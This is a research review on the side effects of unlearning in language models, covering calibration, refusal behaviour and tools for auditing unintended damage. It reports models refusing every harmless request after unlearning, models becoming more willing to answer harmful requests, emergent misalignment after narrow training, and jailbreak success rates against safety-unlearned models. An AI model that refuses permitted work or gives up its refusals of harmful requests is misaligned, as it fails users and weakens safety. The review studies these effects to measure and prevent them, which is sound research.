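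Wei and colleagues used temperature scaling to make the probabilities more reliable. This method divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax, and a T above 1 lowers the model's confidence. At T = 1.6, for example, a 95% preference for "Yes" over "No" becomes 86%. They chose T using 370 true and 370 false statements and report a good match between confidence and accuracy. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) applied a similar procedure to larger models. At T = 1.6, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.144 to 0.062 for Qwen3.5-27B. For Gemma4-31B, it started at 0.077 and hardly changed.

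These figures describe the models used for calibration and don't compare them with unlearned versions. If unlearning makes a model overconfident, a T chosen before unlearning will no longer correct its probabilities. Researchers who rely on calibrated confidence after unlearning would have to remeasure calibration on facts the model was meant to keep.

Wei and colleagues give one example of confidence before and after unlearning. The target was the fact that a firm of architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model also became less certain of two related facts: that the firm is known for its work for a property company, and that this company owns the building. Entropy rose from 0.134 to 0.512 bits for the first and from 0.110 to 0.441 bits for the second. If "Yes" had only one likely alternative, confidence fell from about 98% to 89% and from 99% to 91%. The model still affirmed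 both facts, so an accuracy test would record no change.

The researchers also checked whether models gave the same answers as before on 2,000 neighbouring facts the models were supposed to retain. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the forget set used questions in the same three-option format. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on other facts.

| Method | MMLU | BBH (reasoning) | Same answer on neighbouring facts |
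|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.3% | 56.7% | – |
| NPO | 63.4% | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.3% | 56.5% | 26.2% |
| NegGrad+ | 62.7% | 55.3% | 17.5% |
| SCRUB | 63.8% | 57.2% | 14.5% |

After SCRUB, the model changed its answer on 85% of the neighbouring facts, while its MMLU and BBH scores rose slightly. Wei and colleagues suggest that training on questions in this format directly targets outputs such as "Yes", which causes abrupt changes. When they used plain sentences as the forget set, gradient ascent and SCRUB kept about 95% of the answers but removed much less. NPO's good result in the table also came with weak forgetting.

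The score counts every changed answer equally, whether it went from "Yes" to "Unknown", from "Yes" to "No" or from wrong to right. It therefore can't show whether these models became too cautious or confidently wrong. The researchers already had the probabilities, so they could report each type of change separately, along with the model's confidence, with little extra work.

Gu and colleagues ask the model whether its own answers are reasonable, but this isn't a substitute either. They count the share of "yes" replies without checking whether the answers were correct, so a model that always replied "yes" would score 100%.

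### Can "I don't know" reveal what was removed?

A refusal can draw attention to what it is meant to hide. If a medical chatbot answers most questions about a patient but declines one about HIV treatment, the refusal suggests that there was something to remove. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that an outsider without access to the model's weights can use distinctive refusals to identify the forgotten people or companies and reconstruct most of the forgotten questions.

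This objection is serious when the aim is privacy. It matters much less for hazardous knowledge, because a developer who removes virology from a model has little reason to hide the removal and may well announce it. Gibberish is just as conspicuous, so the objection doesn't favor it either. Invented answers conceal the removal best, but they can spread falsehoods about the person whose data the developer removed, and training a model to invent answers may make it less truthful on other subjects.

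If an unlearned model invents details about most people it has never heard of and declines only for those it has forgotten, each refusal reveals a removed record. Declining in the same words for anyone it knows nothing about would avoid this. ReVa goes some way towards that by taking its refusal direction from questions that were always unanswerable, although Gu and colleagues didn't test whether refusals about forgotten content look like refusals of those questions. A developer could check by asking the unlearned model about forgotten people and made-up ones, and comparing how often and in what words it declines.

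## Refusing harmful requests and other safety behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests they could answer, such as a request for help with a scam. These refusals differ from the "I don't know" answers about forgotten facts in the previous section. After unlearning, a model may refuse fewer harmful requests or more harmless ones, or traits such as its truthfulness or tone may change. A retrained reference would go through the same safety training as the original model, so it should refuse about as often and answer in much the same way. These changes are therefore side effects, even when a developer welcomes them.

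### Why MMLU can stay the same

A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests can still answer MMLU's harmless exam questions exactly as before.

A model that refuses everything can also keep its multiple-choice score. "Sorry" can become its most probable first token without changing how the four answer letters rank, just as the junk fragment did in the earlier invented example.

Most MMLU questions have little to do with truthfulness or tone. A model can know which nerve controls the facial muscles and still repeat popular misconceptions or mistake a negative film review for a positive one.

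### The fine-tuning argument

Unlearning is further training, and further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. Unlearning may therefore weaken refusals even if neither the forget set nor the retain set relates to safety.

The claim that fine-tuning on harmless data can compromise a model's safety goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) provide newer figures in *Exclusive Unlearning*. They trained four small chat models on medical instructions and answers, with no forget loss, and then used a safety model to judge the replies to two sets of plainly harmful questions.

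| Model | Medical multiple choice, before → after | Unsafe replies, first set | Unsafe replies, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.7% → 38.2% | 7.0% → 16.0% | 8.8% → 19.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.9% → 45.0% | 2.0% → 9.0% | 4.6% → 18.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33.9% → 35.7% | 1.0% → 11.0% | 0.9% → 18.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 50.6% → 48.0% | 0.0% → 6.0% | 0.9% → 13.4% |

Unsafe replies became more common in all four models, while multiple-choice accuracy rose in three. The medical training resembles the retain half of an unlearning run, but it probably changes a model more. It was presumably about as long as Sasaki and colleagues' unlearning runs, which lasted 10,000 steps, compared with 125 in the twelve-method study. Many retain losses also keep a model close to its original behaviour instead of teaching it something new.

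In *SoSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) suspect the same effect in specialised science models. One biology model, BioMistral, broke their safety policy in 91.5% of its replies to dangerous scientific requests. They did not compare the model before and after its biology training, so the high rate could have another cause.

Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, explains mathematically why later training tends to hurt. Let L_S be the loss that safety training minimised, d the direction in which unlearning moves the weights, and α the size of the move. Then

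$$L_S(\theta+\alpha d)-L_S(\theta)\approx \alpha\,\nabla L_S(\theta)^{\top}d+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,d^{\top}\nabla^2L_S(\theta)\,d$$

After successful safety training, the gradient of L_S is close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes. If the loss curves upwards in direction d, the second term is positive and safety gets worse. Doubling the size of the move makes this term four times as large, which suggests that a long or forceful run does much more harm than a gentle one. But the loss may be almost flat in the direction a particular method takes. The formula therefore explains how unlearning could weaken refusals, but whether it does has to be measured.

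### Few direct tests

Few researchers seem to have measured refusals before and after removing ordinary or hazardous knowledge. In the most controlled test, Sweeney taught small chat models 64 secret codes paired with project names, used safety training to make them refuse requests tied to those projects, and then tried to remove the codes. The reference model had the same safety training but never learned the codes.

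For each request, Sweeney compared the log-probabilities of a refusal and of a reply that complies:

$$m(\theta)=\log p_\theta(\text{refuse})-\log p_\theta(\text{comply})$$

The score, refusal closure, is 0 when the unlearned model's margin m is the same as before unlearning and 1 when it matches the reference's margin. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, gradient ascent averaged −43.4 and NPO −1.33. RMU stayed near zero but left the codes easy to recover, so it is hard to tell whether it is safe or simply had little effect.

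These scores can't be converted into refusal rates without knowing the gap between the two fixed points. If the margin were 10 before unlearning and 12 for the reference, NPO's score would mean a margin of 7.3, which is still a strong preference for refusing. Gradient ascent's would mean about −77, an overwhelming preference for complying. Gradient ascent's score collapsed even though its objective included a safety term with half the weight of the forget term.

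Like MMLU scoring, the margin compares only a few chosen texts, so it can't show whether gradient ascent has moved most of the probability to junk tokens. If it had, the model would neither refuse nor comply. The test mainly covers models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and its refusals concern the same projects whose codes the model was meant to forget. A single run on a 9-billion-parameter model scored −38.7, so the collapse isn't limited to the smallest models.

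Jiang and colleagues studied hazardous knowledge with a benchmark of 3,000 dangerous requests from six sciences. They found that unlearning reduced policy-breaking replies but may harm performance on science-heavy tasks. The reduction is weak evidence about refusals, because a model that has forgotten how to make a toxin gives fewer dangerous replies even if it has become more willing to help. Testing requests on a subject outside the forget set, such as fraud, would distinguish lost knowledge from a change in willingness to help.

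A control run in *Beyond Forgetting*, which used a randomly chosen direction, comes close to such a test. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 90.3% to 82.7% in Zephyr-7B and stayed at 98.1% in Llama-3-8B. However, neither model's score on the hazardous questions fell by more than about two points, so the run hardly counts as unlearning.

The argument's conclusion is therefore well supported for gradient ascent in one experimental set-up, weakly supported for NPO, and almost untested for RMU, the method researchers most often use to unlearn hazardous knowledge.

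*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) found that narrow unlearning reduced refusals in unrelated subjects while MMLU scores barely changed. The scores were stable partly because the study selected checkpoints that had lost less than 3% on a sample of MMLU subjects. The study unlearned a safety behaviour, so its result doesn't show what happens when a model unlearns knowledge.

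*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about how such effects spread and how easily they reverse. The researchers fine-tuned one 14-billion-parameter model in turn on bad and good financial advice. As in earlier work, the bad advice made the model give harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions. Good advice seemed to repair this lastingly after only about 40 examples, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared, and further bad advice could misalign the model again.

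Rao and colleagues did not use unlearning, and they reproduced the original misalignment, so their work doesn't refute Mushtaq and colleagues' finding. They also saw no strong change in replies to openly harmful requests. Harmful answers to innocent questions and weaker refusals may therefore be separate problems, and a test for one can miss the other.

### Refusing harmless requests and changing traits

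The clearest evidence that safety behaviour can change while MMLU stays put comes from the main experiments in *Beyond Forgetting*. They use a variant of RMU whose forget loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\,\lVert M_\theta(x)-(M_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+c\,w)\rVert^2$$

The vector w is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait. For truthfulness, the researchers trained a small classifier on activations to tell true answers from false ones, and used its weights as w. The forget set was WMDP's biology and computer-security material, and the retain set was Wikitext. For comparison, they repeated each run with a random direction.

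| Model | What the test measures | Original | Random direction | Trait direction | MMLU, random → trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Score on TruthfulQA, multiple answers | 55.0 | 55.9 | 62.3 | 55.9 → 54.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Score on TruthfulQA, multiple answers | 42.6 | 42.9 | 49.9 | 53.6 → 53.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | Negative reviews labelled positive | 13.3% | 16.8% | 44.9% | 55.8 → 54.8 |
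| Mistral-7B | Negative reviews labelled positive | 3.7% | 5.6% | 32.5% | 55.9 → 54.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Harmless requests refused | 8.6% | 9.6% | 37.5% | 54.9 → 51.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmless requests refused | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100% | 62.7 → 62.5 |

The two unlearned Llama models differ by only 0.2 points on MMLU, but one refuses about 5% of harmless requests and the other refuses all of them. The original model scored 63.8, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have approved a model that was useless for conversation. The forget set had nothing to do with everyday requests, and the refusals probably spread to them because the retain set, Wikitext, contains no requests.

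Unlearning can also change a model's behaviour for the better. The models that became more truthful also lost most of their hazardous knowledge. When the researchers tried to make Zephyr less truthful instead, its truthfulness score fell to 40.0 and its MMLU score to 52.0.

These large shifts come from directions the researchers chose on purpose, whereas ordinary RMU uses a random one. The paper proves that a random direction is unlikely to line up with any given trait. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between them is at most ε in size with a probability of at least

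$$1-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

Zephyr's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the chance that the cosine stays below 0.05 is at least 98.8%. But this guarantee covers only one trait at a time, and a model has many. The direction is also only part of what RMU changes, because RMU overwrites the activations for forget texts, while this variant adds to them.

Random directions had little effect on truthfulness and refusals here, but they hurt performance on other tasks, so the results are less reassuring than the paper suggests. In one run on Mistral, the model gave no usable label for 93.2% of the positive reviews, compared with none before unlearning. In another run, Zephyr's accuracy at naming a country's capital without an explicit instruction fell from 24.6% to 11.2%.

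The researchers counted refusals by looking for set phrases, so small changes in the count are unreliable. A similar detector used by Gu and colleagues wrongly flagged 2.3% of non-refusals as refusals. The one-point rises with random directions could therefore be noise, but a rise to 100% is too large to be explained that way.

Needless refusals can also be limited to questions near the forgotten subject. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026) uses the term over-refusal for refusals that spread from the forget set to valid questions in neighbouring areas. Searching for the exact refusal phrase used in training may miss needless refusals. For example, *Unlearning That Lasts* counted those given after unlearning with JensUn, and none used the training phrase, "No idea".

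### Unlearning harmful answers to make a model safer

Some researchers use unlearning to make models safer. They put harmful answers in the forget set so that the model can't produce them even when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals) works.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, use gradient ascent with two restraints. Their method, CKU, first estimates which neurons matter most for ordinary instructions and freezes the top 80% in each layer that it trains. It then minimises

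$$\max(0,\;\lambda+\ell_f)$$

where ℓ_f is the log-probability of the harmful answers and λ here sets a stopping point. If ℓ_f is an average per token, as the results suggest, then at their chosen λ of 1.5 training stops once a typical token's probability has fallen to about 22%. Plain gradient ascent would keep going.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CKU reduced the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 18.7% to 6.0% and of another from 9.0% to 2.7%. The model's MT-Bench score fell only from 8.26 to 8.14, and its score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult open requests, from 32.3 to 32.1. But even deliberate safety unlearning can have mixed effects. Yao and colleagues' gradient-ascent method reduced the success of the second jailbreak, but the first succeeded slightly more often than before, at 22.7%, and the MT-Bench score fell to 7.63.

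*SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) edits weights more selectively. It scores a reply for harm, finds the token that contributes most to that harm, and locates the layers that most promote the token. It then changes those layers to suppress the token, while limiting how much their output on benign text can change.

| Model | Jailbreak success | AlpacaEval win rate | VicunaEval win rate | Perplexity, benign text |
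|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.1% → 4.2% | 66.6 → 69.2 | 80.0 → 77.3 | 15.4 → 16.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 76.0% → 5.1% | 93.6 → 89.1 | 87.5 → 82.7 | 16.2 → 17.3 |
| GPT-J-6B | 82.3% → 5.1% | 92.0 → 91.6 | 89.3 → 88.9 | 15.2 → 16.5 |

The safety gains are large, and the loss of ordinary ability is small except in Llama 2, which lost nearly five points on both tests of reply quality. GPT-J's win rates deserve less weight because they are surprisingly high for an old model without chat training. On harmful text, Vicuna's perplexity rose from 16 to about three billion, far worse than if it had given every token equal probability. Some of this safety may therefore come from an inability to write about the subject at all, which would seem very different to a user from a polite refusal.

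CKU's evaluation counts an attack as successful when the reply lacks a refusal phrase, so gibberish would count as unsafe. A judge that looks for harmful content would normally rate the same gibberish as safe. Sorting replies into refusals, harmful answers and unusable text would avoid both mistakes. CKU's stable scores on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and Arena-Hard make widespread needless refusals unlikely, but these benchmarks aren't designed to catch refusals of innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program.

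Sasaki and colleagues make a model forget everything outside one field, in this case medicine. They train it to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on text it generated itself, while ordinary training preserves its medical answers. When the output is close to uniform, the software replaces it with a fixed refusal. Jailbreaks then succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, and the medical answers were about as good as those of a model trained only on the medical data.

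The models gained this protection but lost most of their other abilities. OLMo-2-7B fell from 71.3% to 0.4% on GSM8K and from 44.2% to 23.1% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing. This loss may be acceptable in a medical assistant but not in a general one. A small amount of later training on ordinary instructions also weakened the protection, raising the rate of unsafe replies to about 40%, as expected from the fine-tuning argument.

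### Refusal examples in the retain set

If training without safety examples weakens refusals, including some should help. The best evidence for this comes from Sasaki and colleagues, who combined the medical training with 40,000 pairs of answers that trained the model to prefer the safe one. Unsafe replies to the plainly harmful questions fell to between 0% and 2.8%, compared with 6% to 19% after medical training alone. Medical multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same or rose. But the models' summaries of patients' questions matched the reference summaries less well in all four cases, a decline in writing that multiple-choice scores again did not show.

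That experiment had no forget loss opposing the safety examples. Mushtaq and colleagues added refusals from the affected subjects to the retain set during unlearning and report that this largely restored refusal behaviour. Their detailed results are more mixed, ranging from full recovery in one subject to none in another. In Sweeney's experiment, gradient ascent destroyed the refusal margin despite the safety term. Refusal examples probably help most when the forget loss is mild or has a stopping point.

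A retain set with many refusals and few harmless requests could also teach the model to refuse too much, especially if the harmless requests look nothing like the harmful ones. It would be better to pair each refusal with an ordinary answer to a harmless question that uses similar words. Rao and colleagues' result suggests matching the lengths of the two kinds of reply as well. Refusals are usually short, so a model that has only learned to give short replies could appear to have gone back to refusing harmful requests.

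## Searching for side effects that no existing test covers

Researchers can only write a test for damage they have already thought of. SUITE's graded questions, for example, cover the subjects and shared words that its designers chose. RMU's trouble with "Challenger" but not "challenger" was found only because someone tried both spellings. Several newer systems look for damage without being told what kind to expect. Some compare the outputs or internals of the original and unlearned models. Another predicts, before unlearning starts, which texts the model will handle worse.

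### Comparing what the two models write

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a system that describes in words how a changed model differs from its original, then tests each description on new prompts. It works in four steps:

1. Software sorts a large bank of prompts into groups on similar subjects, and both models answer every prompt in at most 112 tokens.
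2. GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model in one group and writes a short hypothesis about how they differ.
3. A judge model reads the hypothesis and a single answer to a prompt that GPT-5 has not seen. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
4. A statistical test checks whether the original model's answers really do get higher ratings.

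The test uses the AUC, the chance that an answer from the original model gets a higher rating than one from the changed model. A useless hypothesis has an AUC of about 0.5. With N ratings, half for each model, chance alone moves it by a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

For unlearning, N was 400 and the standard error was 0.029, so a single hypothesis would need an AUC of about 0.55 to pass at the usual 5% level. With dozens of hypotheses, some would pass by chance, so the system sets a stricter threshold designed to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the hypotheses it accepts.

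To check that the system works, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt a trait, such as a love of music or a religious belief. They did this for 36 traits. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis named the trait, even though none of the prompts it came from were about that trait.

They then compared Llama-2-7B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. For contrast, they tested a Llama-3-8B model after editing ten facts into its weights. The table shows how many hypotheses held up, averaged over three runs.

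| Prompts | Hypotheses | Held up, Harry Potter unlearning | Held up, ten edited facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values (Persona) | 135 | 0 | 41 |
| Openings of Wikipedia sentences (BOLD) | 50 | 10 | 37 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 15 | 0.7 | 13 |

The edited model is the best evidence that this approach finds damage nobody would have tested for. One edit changed a man's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards the model kept digressing into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described film actors as exiles and political prisoners. When Pope and colleagues scored Persona the usual way, by the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", the average score changed by only about 1.5 percentage points.

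The unlearned model changed less. GPT-5's summary of one run cites ten accepted hypotheses, all from the Wikipedia prompts. Eight of them support a pattern in which the model leaves blanks, writes fragments or asks the user to fill in the missing word, and six support a pattern in which it gives wrong dates or unfounded numbers. One answer about Betty Boop mentioned both "five years ago" and 1939. None of the accepted hypotheses mentions Harry Potter, so the damage had reached other subjects.

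These findings suggest side effects to test for but don't measure them. The average AUC was 0.59, so the judge, given one answer from each model, would correctly tell which was which about 59% of the time. Each hypothesis combines several claims, and the judge may have relied on only one of them. For example, it could have recognised the unlearned model by its blanks and ignored the dates. Nobody tested the patterns in the summary separately, and one of them, "offensive or threatening content", is based on a single quotation.

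The results also depended on the choice of judge. With either of two other judge models, only one or two of the 200 hypotheses passed, compared with ten for the main judge. The model's behavior probably changed, since chance would rarely produce ten passes out of 50 in repeated runs and a weaker judge can miss a real difference. But a developer who had picked another judge might have concluded that unlearning had no side effects.

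The results depend even more on the prompts. Testing this model on Persona alone would have revealed no side effects. One way to choose prompts with fewer assumptions is to take them from real conversations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and has a language model list the differences between each pair of answers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) passes the answers through a separate model and identifies which of its internal features appear more often for one model's answers than for the other's. This method found bigger differences at a lower cost than two methods based on asking a language model, but the 2026 paper found its own simpler method competitive. Even real prompts would miss a side effect with a rare trigger, such as one capitalised word, unless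 the sample included that trigger.

### Comparing features inside the models

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, look for changes in the models' activations instead of their answers. Their system, MNEME, feeds the same ordinary text to both models and learns a shared dictionary for describing what happens at one layer. Let a be the original model's activations for a piece of text and a′ the unlearned model's. The dictionary first turns both into one code z, then rebuilds each from that code:

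$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\Psi(a,a')\big),\qquad \hat a = zD,\qquad \hat a' = zD'$$

Ψ is a learned function, and TopK keeps only about 100 of the roughly 100,000 entries in the code. Because so few entries can be active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable feature, such as religious language or statistical significance. Every entry has one vector in D for the original model and another in D′ for the unlearned model. If an entry for virology has a long vector in D and a short one in D′, unlearning has probably suppressed that feature.

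A large language model reads the passages that most activate an entry and writes a description of what the entry stands for, which is then shortened to a label such as "religion". The dictionary is trained on 200 million tokens of general text, so an auditor doesn't need the forget set.

Kassem and colleagues used RMU to make three models unlearn hazardous knowledge, then checked how well MNEME's labels matched the MMLU categories in which the models had got worse. The labels were 96% accurate for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, 98% for Zephyr-7B and 92% for Llama-3-8B. Choosing categories at random gave 47%, and GPT-4o's guesses about which subjects would suffer were far less accurate than MNEME's labels.

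These figures are less impressive than they look. If RMU had damaged five of MMLU's 57 subjects, a method that never predicted damage would be 91% accurate. Random choice scores about 50% however many subjects are damaged, so it is easy to beat. For the unlearned models, the paper gives only accuracy. For a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, it also reports that MNEME found 63% of the damaged categories and that 91.5% of its predictions of damage were right. Together with an accuracy of 92%, this implies that only about 18% of the categories got worse, so predicting no damage would have been about 82% accurate. The baselines' figures in the same table make sense only if every category got worse, so the comparison in that table isn't fair.

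The bigger problem is that the unlearning experiment used MMLU scores as the ground truth. A developer can already see which MMLU subjects have suffered by looking at the scores by subject. MNEME would be useful for finding damage that no test covers, but the experiment doesn't show that it finds any. It may also miss small changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing dictionaries of this kind aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes, and removing a few facts is a narrow change.

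### Comparing how the weights respond

TRIAGE, from Ataee and Triantafillou, measures how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions on a set of texts C. For weight i, this sensitivity is the average squared gradient of the loss L:

$$F_i(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

The software computes it before and after unlearning and reports the change as a percentage:

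$$\Delta(C)=\frac{\lVert F(C)-F'(C)\rVert}{\lVert F(C)\rVert}\times 100\%$$

It does this for the forget set, for neighbouring texts from the same field that the model should keep, and for Wikipedia articles. The structural gap is Δ for the forget set minus Δ for the neighbouring texts. A positive gap suggests that unlearning mostly changed what it was meant to change.

Ataee and Triantafillou compared this with a behavioural gap, the percentage fall in multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP minus the percentage fall on MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security questions. The table shows six of the twelve methods they applied to Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives perplexity on the neighbouring texts divided by the original model's.

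| Method | Δ, forget set | Δ, neighbours | Structural gap | Behavioural gap | Perplexity, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05 | 6.04 | +1.01 | +20.5 | 10² |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43 | 6.62 | −0.19 | +4.7 | 10⁵ |
| NPO | 6.06 | 12.24 | −6.18 | +13.0 | 10³⁰ |
| SimNPO | 6.56 | 11.62 | −5.06 | +9.1 | 10²⁹ |
| DPO | 7.60 | 17.82 | −10.22 | +2.7 | 10²⁸ |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17 | 6.86 | −2.69 | −2.3 | 10⁷⁰ |

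Across the twelve methods, the correlation between the two gaps was −0.13. With so few methods, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.65 to 0.5, so a moderate link in either direction is possible. But for adaptive RMU, NPO, SimNPO and DPO, the two gaps point in opposite directions. Multiple choice suggests that these methods mostly affected the target material, while TRIAGE suggests that they changed the neighbouring material at least as much as the target.

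Ataee and Triantafillou leave open whether TRIAGE has detected hidden damage or an internal change with no immediate effect on behaviour. Their perplexity results point to hidden damage for NPO, SimNPO and DPO. After DPO, accuracy on the neighbouring MMLU subjects fell by only 6.6%, but perplexity on neighbouring texts rose by a factor of about 10²⁸. A model that predicts ordinary biology text so badly is unlikely to write well about biology, even if it can still answer multiple-choice questions. The obvious next step would be to have these models write answers about the neighbouring subjects.

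The structural gap has several limits as a measure of damage. Perplexity was enough to detect the problem in these three models, and it doesn't require gradients. The gap is also a difference between percentages with different baselines, because the original model's sensitivity varies between sets of texts. RMU's small positive gap is within the margin of error, since its Δ on neighbouring texts is 6.04 ± 1.19. Finally, TRIAGE compares the unlearned model with the original rather than with a retrained reference, whose weights would also differ from the original's.

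Even with a retrained reference, measurements inside a model can conflict with its behaviour. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, trained such references for models that handle images and text, and examined 170 unlearned models that still answered at least 70% of the retained questions correctly. Of these, 78% were closer to the retrained model than the original was in accuracy on forgotten and retained questions, but 94% were further from it in their activations. Two models can evidently give similar answers through different internal computations, so a large internal change is a reason to test a model further but not proof of harm.

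TRIAGE was more informative about whether forgotten knowledge would return. Ataee and Triantafillou briefly retrained eleven models on forget-set texts, and those with a larger Δ on the forget set tended to regain more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65). TRIAGE also helped to distinguish models that resisted relearning from models that had collapsed. Models with a large Δ on Wikipedia regained almost nothing because they no longer worked properly.

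### Predicting damage before unlearning

In a simple linear model, it is easy to see why damage should gather near the forget set. Suppose the model predicts θ·x for an input x, and one step of gradient ascent pushes it away from the right answer for a forgotten input x_f. The step moves θ along x_f, so the prediction for any other input changes by

$$\eta\, e\,(x_f\cdot x)$$

where η is the step size and e is the model's error on x_f. Inputs that point in a similar direction to x_f change a lot, and unrelated ones hardly change. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves a fuller version, which shows that the differences from a retrained model concentrate on such neighbours. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern in a language model, where answers to retained questions changed more if the model represented those questions similarly to the forget set. Some damage may be unavoidable.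 *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a condition for recognising in advance when a model can't meet a given standard of forgetting without some loss on the retain set.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, tried to predict where unlearning would cause damage. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They removed each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, and measured perplexity on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic and on the other topics. For every combination of model and method, the average rise in perplexity was largest on the forget set and smallest on the other topics.

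Perplexity takes little enough compute to measure on thousands of pairs of texts, but it can rise even when the model retains the facts, for example because the model now assigns higher probability to different phrasing. Su and colleagues therefore wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages and used them to test the Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent.

| Questions about | Perplexity, as a multiple of the original | Accuracy before | Fall in accuracy |
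|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 9.3 points |
| The same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 3.6 points |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 2.9 points |

The 9.3-point fall is the intended effect, and the other two are side effects. Accuracy fell in the same order as perplexity rose, but perplexity rose much more on the same topic than on the others, while the falls in accuracy differ by only 0.7 points. Lost knowledge may therefore spread further from the forget set than perplexity indicates. This check covers one model and one method, and its multiple-choice questions would miss damage to the model's writing.

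The predictor itself estimates how much of the effect leaks from the forget set f to another set of texts e:

$$\rho=\frac{\log\big(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\big)}{\log\big(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\big)}$$

A ρ of 0 means no leakage, and 1 means the other texts were affected as much as the forget set. The averages in the table correspond to about 0.78 for the same topic and 0.52 for the others. The software predicts ρ using only properties of the two sets of texts, such as their length, variety of words and the distance between their average positions in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. That distance was the most useful single property.

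How well the predictor ranks the risks is unclear, because the paper's figures conflict. For UNDIAL, it reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between predicted and actual damage on topics left out of training. Another table, apparently for the same kind of test, gives 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama, 0.54 for gradient ascent and 0.56 for NPO. In that table, the simplest version of the predictor, which used only how close the average positions were, scored 0.60, 0.43 and 0.35. It was as good as the full version for UNDIAL but clearly worse for the other two methods.

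PreUnlearn can show a developer where to look for damage, but not what kind to expect. It was trained on rises in perplexity, so it can't predict needless refusals or invented answers. Distance in meaning would also be a poor guide to failures caused by a shared word or sentence form. Su and colleagues didn't test RMU, and they expect the pattern may differ for methods that work on activations.

### What each approach costs and how to combine them

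| Approach | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing written answers | Outputs of both models | About $0.09 per hypothesis, or $19 for 200, plus the cost of generating at least 16,000 answers |
| MNEME | Activations of both models | Running 200 million tokens through both models, training the dictionary and having a 70-billion-parameter model describe its entries |
| TRIAGE | Weights of both models | 2–3 hours per unlearned model on a machine with three A100 chips, or 9–10 hours for a 32-billion-parameter model |
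| PreUnlearn | Texts, plus past unlearning runs to learn from | About 100 unlearning runs for each model and method, then very little per prediction |

Each of Ataee and Triantafillou's unlearning runs took only 10 to 15 minutes, so checking an unlearned model with TRIAGE takes about ten times as long as producing it. PreUnlearn saves time only for a developer who expects many deletion requests for the same model, because unlearning one or two forget sets and testing the results directly is faster.

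A developer with a small budget could use PreUnlearn's main finding without training a predictor. They could rank harmless texts by their distance from the forget set with an ordinary embedding model, then add some of the nearest texts to the retain set and save the others for testing. Measuring perplexity on those test texts and on general text after unlearning would reveal collapses like the ones seen after NPO and DPO.

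The developer could then compare the two models' written answers to questions about the nearby texts and to a sample of real users' prompts. The developer needs to measure how often each consistent difference occurs. If the unlearned model seems to leave blanks, for instance, the developer can count the blanks in several hundred new answers from each model. Training a copy of the original model on the retain set alone, for the same number of steps, would help identify the cause. If that copy leaves blanks too, the extra training probably caused them, and changing the forget loss is unlikely to help.

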